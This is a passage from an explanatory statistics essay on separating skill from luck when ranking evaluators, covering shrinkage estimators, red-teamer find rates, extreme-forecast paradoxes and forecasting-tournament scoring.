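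To see how the method usually treats a player like Clemente, Efron and Hastie simulated 1,000 early seasons of 90 at-bats each, using the players' later averages as their true skill. James–Stein reduced the total squared error by 39%. But all 1,000 shrunken estimates for Clemente were below his true average of 0.346, with a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.049 for his raw average. The method did worse than the raw averages for four players, the two best and the two worst.

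Shrunken estimates also vary less than the true skills, even when the model is right. In the contest with r = 0.36, the standard deviation is 6 for skill but only 3.6 for the estimates. Of 1,000 entrants, about 48 have a true skill above 60, but only about three have an estimate that high. An employer who needs to know how many evaluators meet some standard shouldn't simply count the estimates that pass it.

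### Find rates when red-teamers make different numbers of attempts

James–Stein in its basic form assumes equal luck in every score, which rarely holds for red-teamers, since one may make ten attempts and another two hundred. For find rates, meaning the share of attempts that expose a flaw, the beta-binomial model is more convenient. It assumes that each red-teamer has a true find rate, that these rates vary between red-teamers according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that attempts succeed independently. After x finds in n attempts,

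estimated find rate = (a + x) / (a + b + n)

In effect, the formula adds *a* + *b* imaginary earlier attempts to every red-teamer's record, with *a* finds among them. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 38, it adds 40 attempts with two finds, an average of 5%.

| Attempts | Finds | Raw rate | Calculation | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 5/50 | 10% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 32/240 | 13.3% |

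The red-teamer with 200 attempts now ranks higher, despite having half the raw rate of the one with 10. The formula keeps n/(n + 40) of each raw rate's distance from the average, where n is the number of attempts. That is 20% for 10 attempts and 83% for 200. The order is still uncertain, since under this model there is about a 77% chance that the red-teamer with 200 attempts is truly better.

To fit a and b, the tester needs the results of everyone in the comparison group, including those who found nothing. The group's average determines a/(a + b). The sum a + b depends on how much find rates vary beyond what luck would produce, and it is larger when red-teamers are more alike. With an average of 5%, the ranking above reverses only if a + b is more than about 17. If red-teamers differed enough that a + b was 10, the estimates would be 17.5% and 14.5%, and the one who made ten attempts would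 still rank higher.

Efron and Morris found a similar reversal in data on the parasitic infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure was 29% above the expected rate, but that estimate was very noisy. Shrinkage cut it to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth.

Forecasting contests sometimes use a rougher correction. Metaculus ranked the bots in its spring 2026 tournament by total points instead of average points, to reduce the influence of lucky bots that had answered few questions. One bot's average would have placed it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Ranking by total is equivalent to multiplying each average by the share of questions answered, which pulls averages toward zero regardless of how much luck they contain.

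### Ten professional forecasters

In the same tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the professionals' results without their names. Their average scores, where higher is better, were 25.30, 24.06, 23.89, 23.37, 23.02, 22.91, 22.25, 22.14, 20.57 and 18.58.

It is tempting to conclude that the first forecaster, Pro A, is much better than the last, Pro J. But each average has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 points either way. Dividing the half-width of each interval by 1.98 gives its standard error, and the squares of these standard errors average about 12.4. That is the luck variance if the forecasters' luck is unrelated. The ten averages themselves have a variance of only 3.6, and S is 32.6, so the bracket in the James–Stein formula is

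1 − (7 × 12.4) / 32.6 = −1.66

The positive-part version replaces this with zero, and all ten forecasters get the same estimate, 22.6.

The forecasters may still differ in skill. Ten equally skilled forecasters with unrelated luck would produce scores with a variance this small only about 2% of the time. These ten probably shared much of their luck because they answered nearly the same questions. Shared luck widens the intervals without affecting the ranking, so 12.4 is too high for comparing the forecasters with one another.

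The size of the overestimate depends on the correlation between their errors, which isn't in the table. For any correlation up to about 0.62, all ten estimates stay at 22.6. With a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the 12.4 affects the ranking, r rises to 0.47, and the estimates range from 20.7 to 23.9.

Someone with the full data could settle this by subtracting Pro J's score from Pro A's on each question and seeing how much the differences vary. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the 6.7-point gap would be about 2.8 standard errors. That would be strong evidence if the two forecasters had been named in advance, but it is less convincing for the widest of 45 possible gaps. Metaculus similarly warns that the more individuals it compares, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place. The published intervals alone can't support a ranking of these ten people.

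### Tweedie's formula

James–Stein keeps the same fraction of every evaluator's lead, whether it is small or enormous. Tweedie's formula lets the fraction change with the score, and it doesn't require anyone to specify how skill is distributed. The statistician Herbert Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to M. K. Tweedie. If luck is normal with variance σ², then

expected skill given score z = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z)

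where f is the density of the scores, meaning the height of a smoothed histogram of everyone's results.

If f falls steeply at z, far more evaluators score just below z than just above it, so someone who scored z is more likely to be a slightly weaker evaluator who had good luck than a slightly stronger one who had bad luck. Because the slope is negative, the formula lowers the estimate. If f is flat at z, the two possibilities are equally likely, and the formula leaves the score unchanged.

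The formula gives the same estimate as the earlier one when scores follow a normal distribution. In the contest with an average of 50 and a variance of 100, the slope of log f at 75 is −25/100 = −0.25. With a luck variance of 64, the estimate is 75 − 64 × 0.25 = 59.

Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, proposed Tweedie's formula as a simple way to correct the largest of many estimates. Efron and Hastie apply it to a prostate cancer study that compared patients with healthy people on 6,033 genes. Gene 610 had the largest difference, at 5.29 standard errors, which Tweedie's formula reduces to 4.03. The normal model behind James–Stein would reduce it to about 1.2, or 22% of the original value. Most of the genes seem to have little or no effect, so the normal model shrinks every score heavily, while Tweedie's formula can shrink the few scores far from the rest less.

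Efron and Hastie checked the formula on 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 known true effects. The 20 highest raw scores in each set were about one standard error too high on average. After correction, the errors in those scores were centred on zero and no more variable than before.

Geneticists use the same approach to correct the winner's curse in genome scans. According to *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, it uses the results for all the variants, whereas the conditional likelihood method corrects each variant using only that variant's result.

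The drawback is that the tester has to estimate the slope of f at the top of the table, where scores are scarce. Six thousand genes provide enough data to do this reasonably well, but ten forecasters don't. Even with a hundred evaluators, the slope near the winner depends heavily on how the tester smooths the histogram.

### Which evaluators belong in the comparison group?

All these methods use data from other evaluators, so the estimate can change with the choice of group. The correction that Xu and colleagues found disappointing on SWE-bench Verified treated all 173 systems as one group, although the useful comparison was among the few competing for first place.

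The choice of group can change the ranking, as the Metaculus scores show. On the 99 shared questions, Pro J averaged 18.58 and the bot GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49. If the tester shrinks each score toward the average of its own group, using the intervals as published, Pro J rises to the professionals' average of 22.6 and the bot falls toward the bots' lower average, which puts Pro J ahead. If the tester puts everyone in one group and applies the same shrinkage to every score, the bot stays ahead.

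Neither grouping is always right. Shrinking Pro J's record toward the other professionals' average makes sense if whoever recruited them applied much the same standard to all ten, but less sense if Pro J joined by a different route.

The red-team example is just as sensitive. Suppose the two red-teamers are specialists, and specialists average 15%, with a + b still at 40. The estimates become 9/50 = 18% for three finds in ten attempts and 36/240 = 15% for 30 in 200, which restores the order of the raw rates. The tester should choose the group using facts known before the test, such as training or earlier results, because calling someone a specialist on the basis of their three quick finds would count the same luck twice.

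Earlier results can also show that an evaluator doesn't belong with the others. Efron and Hastie point out that any baseball fan would have known Clemente had led the league in batting over several previous years, and would not have grouped him with 17 ordinary hitters.

### Evaluators who really are exceptional

Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, address how to protect unusual individuals from too much shrinkage, which Efron named the Clemente problem. They trace it to the assumption that skill follows a normal distribution, together with squared error. A wider normal distribution wouldn't solve it, because it would reduce shrinkage for everyone, including ordinary players with lucky scores.

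One remedy is to limit how far the formula can move any score. Efron and Morris tried a version that could move a player's transformed average by at most 0.68 standard errors. It predicted 0.351 for Clemente, close to his actual 0.346, but its total error was higher than ordinary James–Stein's (about 5.8 instead of 5.0). A version with a looser limit predicted 0.334 for him and reduced the total error to about 4.5. These results come from a single season, so they don't show which limit is best in general.

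The other remedy is to assume that skill has heavy tails, meaning that extremely good and extremely bad evaluators are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one entrant in a hundred in the earlier contest has a true skill of 80, and the rest are as before.

| Score | Estimate if skill is normal | Estimate if 1% are stars |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 59 | 63 |
| 90 | 64 | 79 |

A score of 75 is still much more likely to come from a lucky ordinary entrant than from a star, so the estimate hardly changes. But ordinary entrants almost never score 90, and someone who does is about 95% likely to be a star.

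Heavy-tailed distributions produce the same pattern without a separate category of stars. Pericchi and Pérez show that with the double-exponential distribution, the pull toward the average grows up to a limit and then stays there. With the Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the pull eventually fades as the score becomes more extreme. Both shrink scores near the average slightly more than the normal model does. On the baseball data, the best of their heavy-tailed models reduced prediction error by up to 7%. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) uses heavy tails for the same reason when it screens companies for sustained superior performance.

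The difference can be large when one individual is far ahead. In an example from *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (2015), one score is 10 standard errors above zero and the rest are pure noise. Shrinking every score by the same fraction cuts the top one to about 5, even though luck almost never produces a score of 10. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) proves that, for a class of heavy-tailed models, the correction disappears as the score grows. That result assumes luck is normally distributed, so it doesn't cover rare, large errors such as those caused by a leaked answer key.

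A tester with only a few evaluators can't tell from their scores whether skill has heavy tails, because that depends on how common exceptionally skilled people are. The tester has to judge this from larger data sets or from what people already know about the candidates.

### Does shrinkage protect against selection?

Some statisticians have argued that a proper shrinkage estimate needs no further correction for the winner's curse. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who made this argument in 1994. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution of skill across evaluators assumed before anyone sees the scores, and updates it using all the data. Someone who has all the scores already knows who came first, so being told which evaluator won can't change the estimate.

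The argument is correct, but it requires a prior that is right for the whole field. Efron and Hastie call this the "catch" and warn that choosing such a prior becomes difficult and possibly dangerous when there are many quantities to estimate. The argument also requires using the whole table. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, work out what happens when an analyst uses only the winner's own score.

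In one of their examples, the true effects of ten treatments have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. If the best treatment scores 3.25, the usual formula for a single score estimates its true effect as 3.25/5 = 0.65. The correct estimate, given that this was the highest of the ten scores, is 0.40. The formula overestimates the effect because it ignores the nine lower scores, which are evidence that the part of the effect the treatments share is small. When the errors are more strongly correlated than the true effects, the formula instead underestimates the winner, and this could easily be the case for forecasters who answer the same questions.

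What was selected also matters. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Mandel and Rinott in which people see an experiment's results only if it had at least two successes. This could happen in red-teaming in two ways.

- A company gives thousands of red-teamers one session of ten attempts each, and publishes every session with at least two finds. With the Beta(2, 38) prior, a red-teamer whose published session has three finds still has an estimated find rate of 10%. The prior describes everyone who took part, and the selection is no problem.
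- A single red-teamer runs one session after another, and publishes only a session with at least two finds. Three finds in the published session now imply a rate of only about 7%, because even a mediocre red-teamer will eventually have such a session.

A reader who sees only the published session can't tell these apart.

The prior can also come from selected records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) discusses companies that run many experiments and launch the changes that pass a set test. An analysis that uses only the launched changes needs an extra adjustment that an analysis of all the experiments doesn't. The same applies to an evaluator leaderboard that shows only its top ten out of 100. In the contest with a true average of 50, those ten would average about 67. No amount of shrinkage toward 67 can bring a winner's score of 75 down to the right estimate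 of 59.

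## When an extreme success points to lower skill

When every score contains the same amount of luck, shrinkage can remove most of a winner's lead, but the winner still has the highest expected skill. In the contest with r = 0.36, an entrant who scores 75 has a higher expected skill than one who scores 65. This order can reverse when some evaluators predict more boldly than others or get more erratic results. The most spectacular record may then belong to someone who is probably less skilled than people with duller records.

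### Ninety careful forecasters and ten reckless ones

Suppose 100 forecasters predict the economy every quarter. Ninety of them are careful, and when a shock such as a sudden recession occurs, each has a 5% chance of having predicted it. The other ten are reckless, and each has a 30% chance, because they predict shocks all the time.

| | Everyone | Called one shock | Called two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
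| Careful forecasters | 90 | 4.5 | 0.225 |
| Reckless forecasters | 10 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Share who are reckless | 10% | 40% | 80% |

Here, a second success doubles the chance that the forecaster is reckless, from 40% to 80%, even though people usually take a second success as a sign that the first was no fluke.

The result depends on how much more often the reckless forecasters call shocks. If they caught 10% of shocks instead of 30%, their share would be 18% after one correct call and 31% after two. The calculation also assumes that, among forecasters of the same type, calling one shock doesn't make a forecaster more or less likely to call another.

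### How overreacting produces correct calls

In 2010, the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They derived this from a formal model, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and a survey of professional forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that forecasters who use all the available information seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to what they have just seen predict extreme outcomes more often, so they are more likely to have predicted one that happens.

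An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose inflation varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 1. Every forecaster sees a signal equal to the coming deviation plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance of the signals is noise, so the best forecast of the deviation is half the signal, just as a score should be shrunk by half when r is 0.5. Careful forecasters halve the signal, and overreacting ones forecast the full signal.

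Here, a shock is any deviation above 2, and a call is any forecast above 2. An overreacting forecaster makes a call whenever the signal exceeds 2, while a careful one does so only when it exceeds 4.

| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shocks called | 6% | 64% |
| Share of calls that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the two types are equally common, someone who has just called a shock is an overreactor about 91% of the time. Yet overreactors' average squared error is twice that of the other type, and more than four in five of their calls are wrong. Both types have equally good information and differ only in how they use it.

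The economists Halperin and Mazlish found broader evidence that economic forecasts tend to be too extreme. In average survey forecasts from 89 countries, going back as far as 1989, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low. Because these are averages, we would need individual records to know whether the people who called the extremes were worse forecasters than their colleagues.

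### The Wall Street Journal forecasters

Denrell and Fang found that forecasters in the Wall Street Journal's Survey of Economic Forecasts who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. According to the Freakonomics podcast, the newspaper asked about 50 leading economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation and unemployment, and Fang examined seven consecutive surveys.

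In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, also had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, one of the few forecasters to predict high inflation when most expected it to be low. Sohn credited an intuition he developed after visiting a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

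One analyst's poor record and one anecdote about jeans are weak evidence, and choosing them because they are striking is also selection on extremes. One reason for caution is that the Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four other economists on the forecasts they made in January 2024. The correlation across all the forecasters is more informative. According to an unsigned post on the markets blog Daily Speculations, the correlation between forecasters' records on extreme outcomes and their average error was 0.53, where extreme means more than 20% above or below the average prediction.

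The post's first objection is that the data cover only about three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and were already old when the findings drew wide attention in 2013. This is a serious limitation. A correlation of 0.53 among 50 people would rarely arise by chance if their errors were unrelated, but all 50 faced the same economy. Someone who always expected high inflation could have been right several times because of one upswing, and a different bias might have succeeded in another three years. Success on extremes went with poor accuracy in that period, but the survey can't show how often this happens.

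The second objection is that the correlation is partly built in, because people whose forecasts are far from the average will have large errors. This is close to Denrell and Fang's own claim. A correct extreme call lowers the caller's average error, so callers who still had worse records must have missed badly on other forecasts.

The laboratory experiments, which don't depend on one period of economic history, gave the same result, according to Denrell's interview. On average, the people whose wild bets paid off were the worst predictors. The economist John Cochrane (2014) quotes a similar example from political forecasting, in an account of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of some three hundred experts. Those who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania, which didn't happen.

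### When a higher score means higher skill

The reckless forecasters in these examples are worse than the careful ones. But an extreme success can point to lower skill even if bold and cautious evaluators are equally skilled on average.

A higher score always means higher expected skill, however skill varies across the field, if scores have the monotone likelihood ratio property. Scores have this property if, for every pair of skill levels, the chance that the more skilled evaluator gets a given score, divided by the chance that the less skilled one does, keeps rising as the score rises. This is true when luck follows the same normal distribution for everyone, so the formula for equal noise always ranks evaluators in the order of their scores.

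The assumption that a better result indicates higher skill fails when some evaluators are much more erratic than others and we don't know which. Suppose skill averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the steady half of evaluators and 3 for the erratic half.

| Score | Chance that the evaluator is erratic | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
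| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

For a steady evaluator r is 0.8, so a score of 2 suggests a skill of 1.6. For an erratic one r is 0.1, so the same score suggests a skill of 0.2. If we knew an evaluator's type, a higher score would always suggest higher skill. But steady evaluators almost never score 4, so an evaluator with that score is probably erratic, and we should ignore nine tenths of the score. Beyond 4 the expected skill rises again slowly, but it doesn't return to 0.78 until the score reaches about 7.8.

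Likewise, an extreme failure can point to higher skill than a moderate one. An evaluator who scores −4 has an expected skill of −0.43, compared with −0.78 for one who scores −2. An employer who fires whoever had the worst failure may therefore be firing the wrong person.

With fifty evaluators of each type, the top scorer will almost always be erratic, with a score of about 7.1 but an expected skill of only 0.7. The best scorer among the fifty steady evaluators has an expected skill of about 2.0, so a tester who doesn't know the types and picks the top scorer gets a much less skilled evaluator on average. To find the better one, the tester needs to know how much each evaluator's results vary from case to case, and then shrink each score by its own r.

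The reversal gets worse when the erratic evaluators are also less skilled. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a model, published by the organisation theorist James March in 1991, in which firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the most variable performance becomes increasingly likely to win, regardless of its average.

For example, suppose the careful evaluators' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reckless ones' average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. If one of each competes, the careful one wins about 62% of the time. If fifty of each compete, a reckless one comes first more than 99% of the time. The larger field nearly guarantees a winner from the group with the lower average, whereas in the earlier contests with equal luck it produced a slightly more skilful winner.

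### Success that feeds on itself

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed how a similar reversal can arise when early success makes later success more likely. In their model, performance depends on skill and on how strongly early results reinforce themselves. Liu and Tsay explain that skill varies less between people than reinforcement does, because competition has already removed most of the unskilled. Small differences in early luck can then grow until they outweigh differences in skill. Denrell writes on his website that an extreme result indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics more than exceptional skill. People with very good but not extraordinary results may therefore have the highest expected skill.

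If two equally able red-teamers start work and one makes a find in the first week that reaches the newspapers, companies may offer that person early access to new models, a larger computing budget and experienced colleagues, all of which lead to more finds. Five years later, that person may have a much better record than the other. A third red-teamer with a moderately good record and none of these advantages could be more skilled than either of them.

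Liu and Tsay illustrate the pattern with 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 had a predicted peak between 40th and 45th, on average, for their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. One of Liu and Tsay's examples is the Korean performer PSY, whose *Gangnam Style* spread around the world through a combination of early luck and word of mouth that he couldn't repeat. The chart data fit the model but don't isolate its mechanism, since an act may also change its style or promotion after a big hit.

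The dip in quality can occur below the highest levels of success. In *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu ask whether products with a higher market share can ever be expected to have lower average quality, and Liu and Tsay ask a similar question about academic papers. In an exploratory survey of management and psychology academics, Liu and Tsay found that among moderately highly cited papers, more citations could go with fewer votes for impact, particularly in management. Their explanation is that a mediocre paper with a lucky start can reach this range, while a better paper with an unlucky start gets stuck just below it. At the very top, citations and quality can rise together again.

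So there is no general rule that second place indicates more skill than first. The position of any dip depends on how luck and reinforcement work in the field, and someone would have to measure it before using it to choose an evaluator.

### The paradox of selection

Looking for evaluators who have survived many rounds of testing is often more reliable than trusting a single success. However, in *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found conditions under which the longest survivors are less likely to be skilled than those who have survived for a shorter time.

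Denrell and colleagues simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm has a skill of either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and its performance is skill plus luck. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. Each firm draws its luck once, when it enters, and keeps it for as long as it survives. They ran the simulation 10,000 times for each of two kinds of luck.

When luck was normally distributed, the share of high-skill firms rose over time. When luck came from a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose long tails produce enormous values fairly often, the share rose at first, then fell nearly to its starting value of 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to have high skill than firms that had survived 20.

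We can see why by applying the ratio test to a single firm.

| Performance | Chance of high skill, normal luck | Chance of high skill, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50.5% |

When luck is long-tailed, a performance of 100 almost certainly came from enormous luck, and one extra point of skill barely changes the chance of reaching it. A performance of about 1.6 is the best evidence of skill. As weak firms leave, the standard for survival keeps rising, so the firms that remain longest are those with extreme performance, which is weak evidence of skill.

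The paradox disappears if luck changes every period, because a firm can't survive 20 rounds on one stroke of luck. In those simulations, the share of skilled firms rose steadily, even with long-tailed luck. In an intermediate case, each period's luck adds to what the firm has already accumulated, and the share of skilled firms eventually falls if enough firms leave in each period.

For evaluators, the number of rounds matters less than whether the luck in each round is independent of the luck in the others. A company that retests its automated graders every year on the same 100 cases is mostly repeating one test, so a grader that happened to suit those cases will pass every year. New cases each year would reveal that its scores were inflated by luck, just as a held-out test does for a winner with an inflated score.

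Long tails also matter more for some scores than for others. An average Brier score or a share of correct verdicts always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much luck can affect it. Trading profits and errors in forecasts of quantities have no such ceiling. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts and found that the errors appeared to have very fat tails. Bounded scores can still show the other kind of reversal, in which some evaluators are more erratic than others.

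### Why people reward the top performer anyway

Experiments by Denrell and Liu suggest that people tend to reward the highest performers even when a less extreme result is better evidence of skill. In an interview, Denrell reports a similar pattern from his work with Fang, in which people remember those who made wild but successful bets for their hits. In another series of experiments on risky decisions, participants preferred to study the most successful people rather than the least successful, and imitating them led participants to take more risks and get poorer results.

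In all these cases, people neglect variability, treating a high score as equally good evidence whether luck played a small or large part in producing it. Denrell compares a running race with stock trading. Nobody wins the Olympic 100 metres without being an exceptional runner, so it makes sense to admire the winner. Trading results vary much more for reasons unrelated to skill, but people admire the top trader in the same way. Liu and Tsay make the related point that copying the most successful people can be a good shortcut where success reflects skill, but becomes harmful when people carry the habit over to settings where it doesn't.

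Some bold predictors may be exploiting this. The economist Arnold Kling (2011) compares them to bridge players who "play for a swing" by deliberately making a bid that others with the same cards would not make. The tactic loses on average, but it scores very well when it works. Kling warns against judging such players only by their successes.

### Isn't calling rare events the job?

An employer might reply that the comparison with careful forecasters is unfair. Companies hire evaluators to warn them about rare and serious problems, which a forecaster who misses 95% of shocks rarely does. On this view, only the supposedly reckless forecaster is doing the job, and a poor average on ordinary quarters is irrelevant.

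Average accuracy can indeed hide the ability an employer wants, but catching shocks is easy for anyone who constantly predicts them. On *Freakonomics*, the economist Steven Levitt says that his mother predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. If those were the only two crashes, she caught both, but her warnings were worthless because she also gave them in the other 13 years. Judging forecasters only on the times when disaster struck favours people like her, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

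We need the false-alarm rate to tell insight from recklessness. This is the share of quiet quarters in which a forecaster predicts a shock. Suppose shocks come in one quarter out of 20, and there is a third type of forecaster, who is both bold and insightful.

| Forecaster | Shocks called | False-alarm rate | Chance of a shock after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 0.5% | 34% |
| Reckless | 30% | 28% | 5% |
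| Insightful | 30% | 1% | 61% |

The chance of a shock stays close to its usual 5% after a reckless forecaster's alarm. It rises to 61% after an insightful forecaster's alarm, nearly twice as high as after a careful forecaster's. The employer is looking for the insightful forecaster, who also catches six times as many shocks as the careful one.

Correct calls can't distinguish insightful forecasters from reckless ones, because both call the same share of shocks. If the ten bold forecasters in the first example had all been insightful, the same arithmetic would have given a forecaster with two correct calls in a row an 80% chance of being one of the best in the field. Denrell says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". That is too strong as a general claim. Such predictions are evidence of boldness, and whether boldness suggests competence depends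 on what share of bold forecasters are insightful.

A forecaster's record in quiet quarters can separate recklessness from insight sooner than the next shock can. Suppose a bold forecaster is equally likely to be reckless or insightful. After ten quiet quarters without a false alarm, the chance that the forecaster is insightful rises to 96%. With three false alarms in those ten quarters, the forecaster is almost certainly reckless. Ten quarters is two and a half years, whereas the next shock takes five years to arrive on average, and calling it correctly would still leave the odds at 50–50.

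Judging a forecaster's reliability requires counting all of their alarms. Kling quotes a list of failed predictions by Nouriel Roubini, the economist famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2009 Roubini expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it finished just under $80. In March 2009 he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, and it ended above 1,115. These misses are a useful corrective to his reputation, but a critic's list of misses is as selective as an admirer's list of hits, so neither gives a false-alarm rate.

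One of Kling's readers argues that people should listen to contrarians for their understanding of how the system works, not for their answers. An employer can accept this and still decline to rely on their warnings. A warning may point out a mechanism that everyone else overlooked, and other people can check that reasoning whatever the forecaster's record.

Usually nobody compiles a full tally of hits and misses. Levitt says that people whose wild prediction came true have every reason to keep mentioning it, while hardly anyone gains by listing their failures. On the same programme, Tetlock says that people take "could" to mean anything from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, so a warning that something could happen is almost impossible to score as a false alarm. An employer who wants to know the false-alarm rate has to ask for a probability and a deadline in advance, and record the quarters in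 which nothing happened.

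## What forecasting tournaments show about luck and lasting skill

Forecasting tournaments keep records that employers usually lack. Entrants give probabilities for clearly worded questions with deadlines, and the organisers score every answer, including those about events that never happened. Some tournaments have followed the same people for several years, so we can see how much of a forecaster's early success lasts.

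### Three parts of a Brier score

The expected Brier score has two parts, unavoidable uncertainty and a penalty for giving the wrong probability. The score a forecaster actually gets also contains luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, separates all three. Suppose an event has a true chance of p and a forecaster says q, and let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With lower scores better, as before, the score is

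(X − q)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

The first and last terms are the uncertainty and the penalty. The middle term is luck, which averages zero because X averages p.

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance to an event whose true chance is 50% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The average is 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the event's uncertainty and only 0.01 from the forecaster's error. Luck moves the score 0.1 above or below that average. A forecaster who knows the true chance and says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

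Over many such questions the average penalty stays at 0.01, but the effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 50 questions, roughly the length of a Metaculus Cup, the forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points still beats the perfect one about 24% of the time. After 100 questions, the standard deviation due to luck is 0.01, the same size as the penalty, and the chance is about 16%. After 400 questions it is about 2%.

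Smaller errors take many more questions to detect. On 50–50 questions, an error of e adds an average penalty of e² per question, while luck has a standard deviation of e per question. The total penalty therefore reaches two standard deviations of luck after 4/e² questions, which is 100 questions for an error of 20 points, 400 for 10 points and 1,600 for 5 points.

### Comparing two forecasters

In practice, forecasters can't be compared with a perfect forecaster, because nobody knows the true probabilities. But comparing two forecasters on the same questions cancels much of their luck. If an event has a true chance of 80%, luck makes the score of someone who says 80% vary with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the score of someone who says 70% vary with a standard deviation of 0.16. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.08, because the same outcome helps or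 hurts both.

MacKay turns this into a simple test:

1. On each question, subtract one forecaster's probability from the other's and square the result.
2. Average the squares over all N questions and take the square root. Call this δ, the typical difference between their forecasts.
3. Divide δ by √N. Luck in the gap between their average scores has at most this standard deviation.
4. If the gap is more than twice as large, equal ability becomes implausible.

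If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores after 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. This test doesn't require the true probability p of each event, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed a quarter, which limits how much luck can affect the score on any question. The test assumes that the questions are unrelated and that somebody picked the two forecasters before seeing the scores.

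In the earlier example of fifty events, each with a true chance of 80%, one forecaster said 80% and the other 65%. The better forecaster should lead by 0.0225 on average, but needs a lead of 0.042 to pass the test. With about 180 questions, the expected lead would be large enough to pass, but the actual lead would still fall short about half the time.

MacKay applies the test to a tournament he won. The mathematics department at York asked its members for probabilities of a win, draw and loss in each of the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He scored 0.298, where lower is better and giving every outcome a probability of one third would score 0.333. The runner-up, his head of department, was 0.002 behind. MacKay estimates that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he was probably lucky. There was only enough data to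 rank the top 15 to 20 entrants to within three to five places either way.

### Why the most accurate forecasters may never win

With hundreds of entrants, the winner may not be among the most accurate. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each. Each contestant had an error size, from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. On each question, the simulation randomly added that error to the true probability or subtracted it, keeping the result between 0% and 100%.

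In one-on-one contests, the more accurate forecaster usually won. A perfect forecaster beat someone with a typical error of 0.1 about 87% of the time, and someone with an error of 0.3 virtually always. But in the full tournament, the most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

The reason is easiest to see when every true probability is 50%, a case Aldous also uses. Over 100 questions, a contestant with a typical error of e has an expected total score of 25 + 100e², with a standard deviation of 10e due to luck. The last column below shows the total that the luckiest 1% of contestants with each error would reach or beat.

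| Typical error | Expected total | Standard deviation of luck | Luckiest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 0.5 | 24.1 |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 23.7 |
| 0.15 | 27.25 | 1.5 | 23.8 |
| 0.2 | 29.0 | 2.0 | 24.3 |
| 0.3 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |

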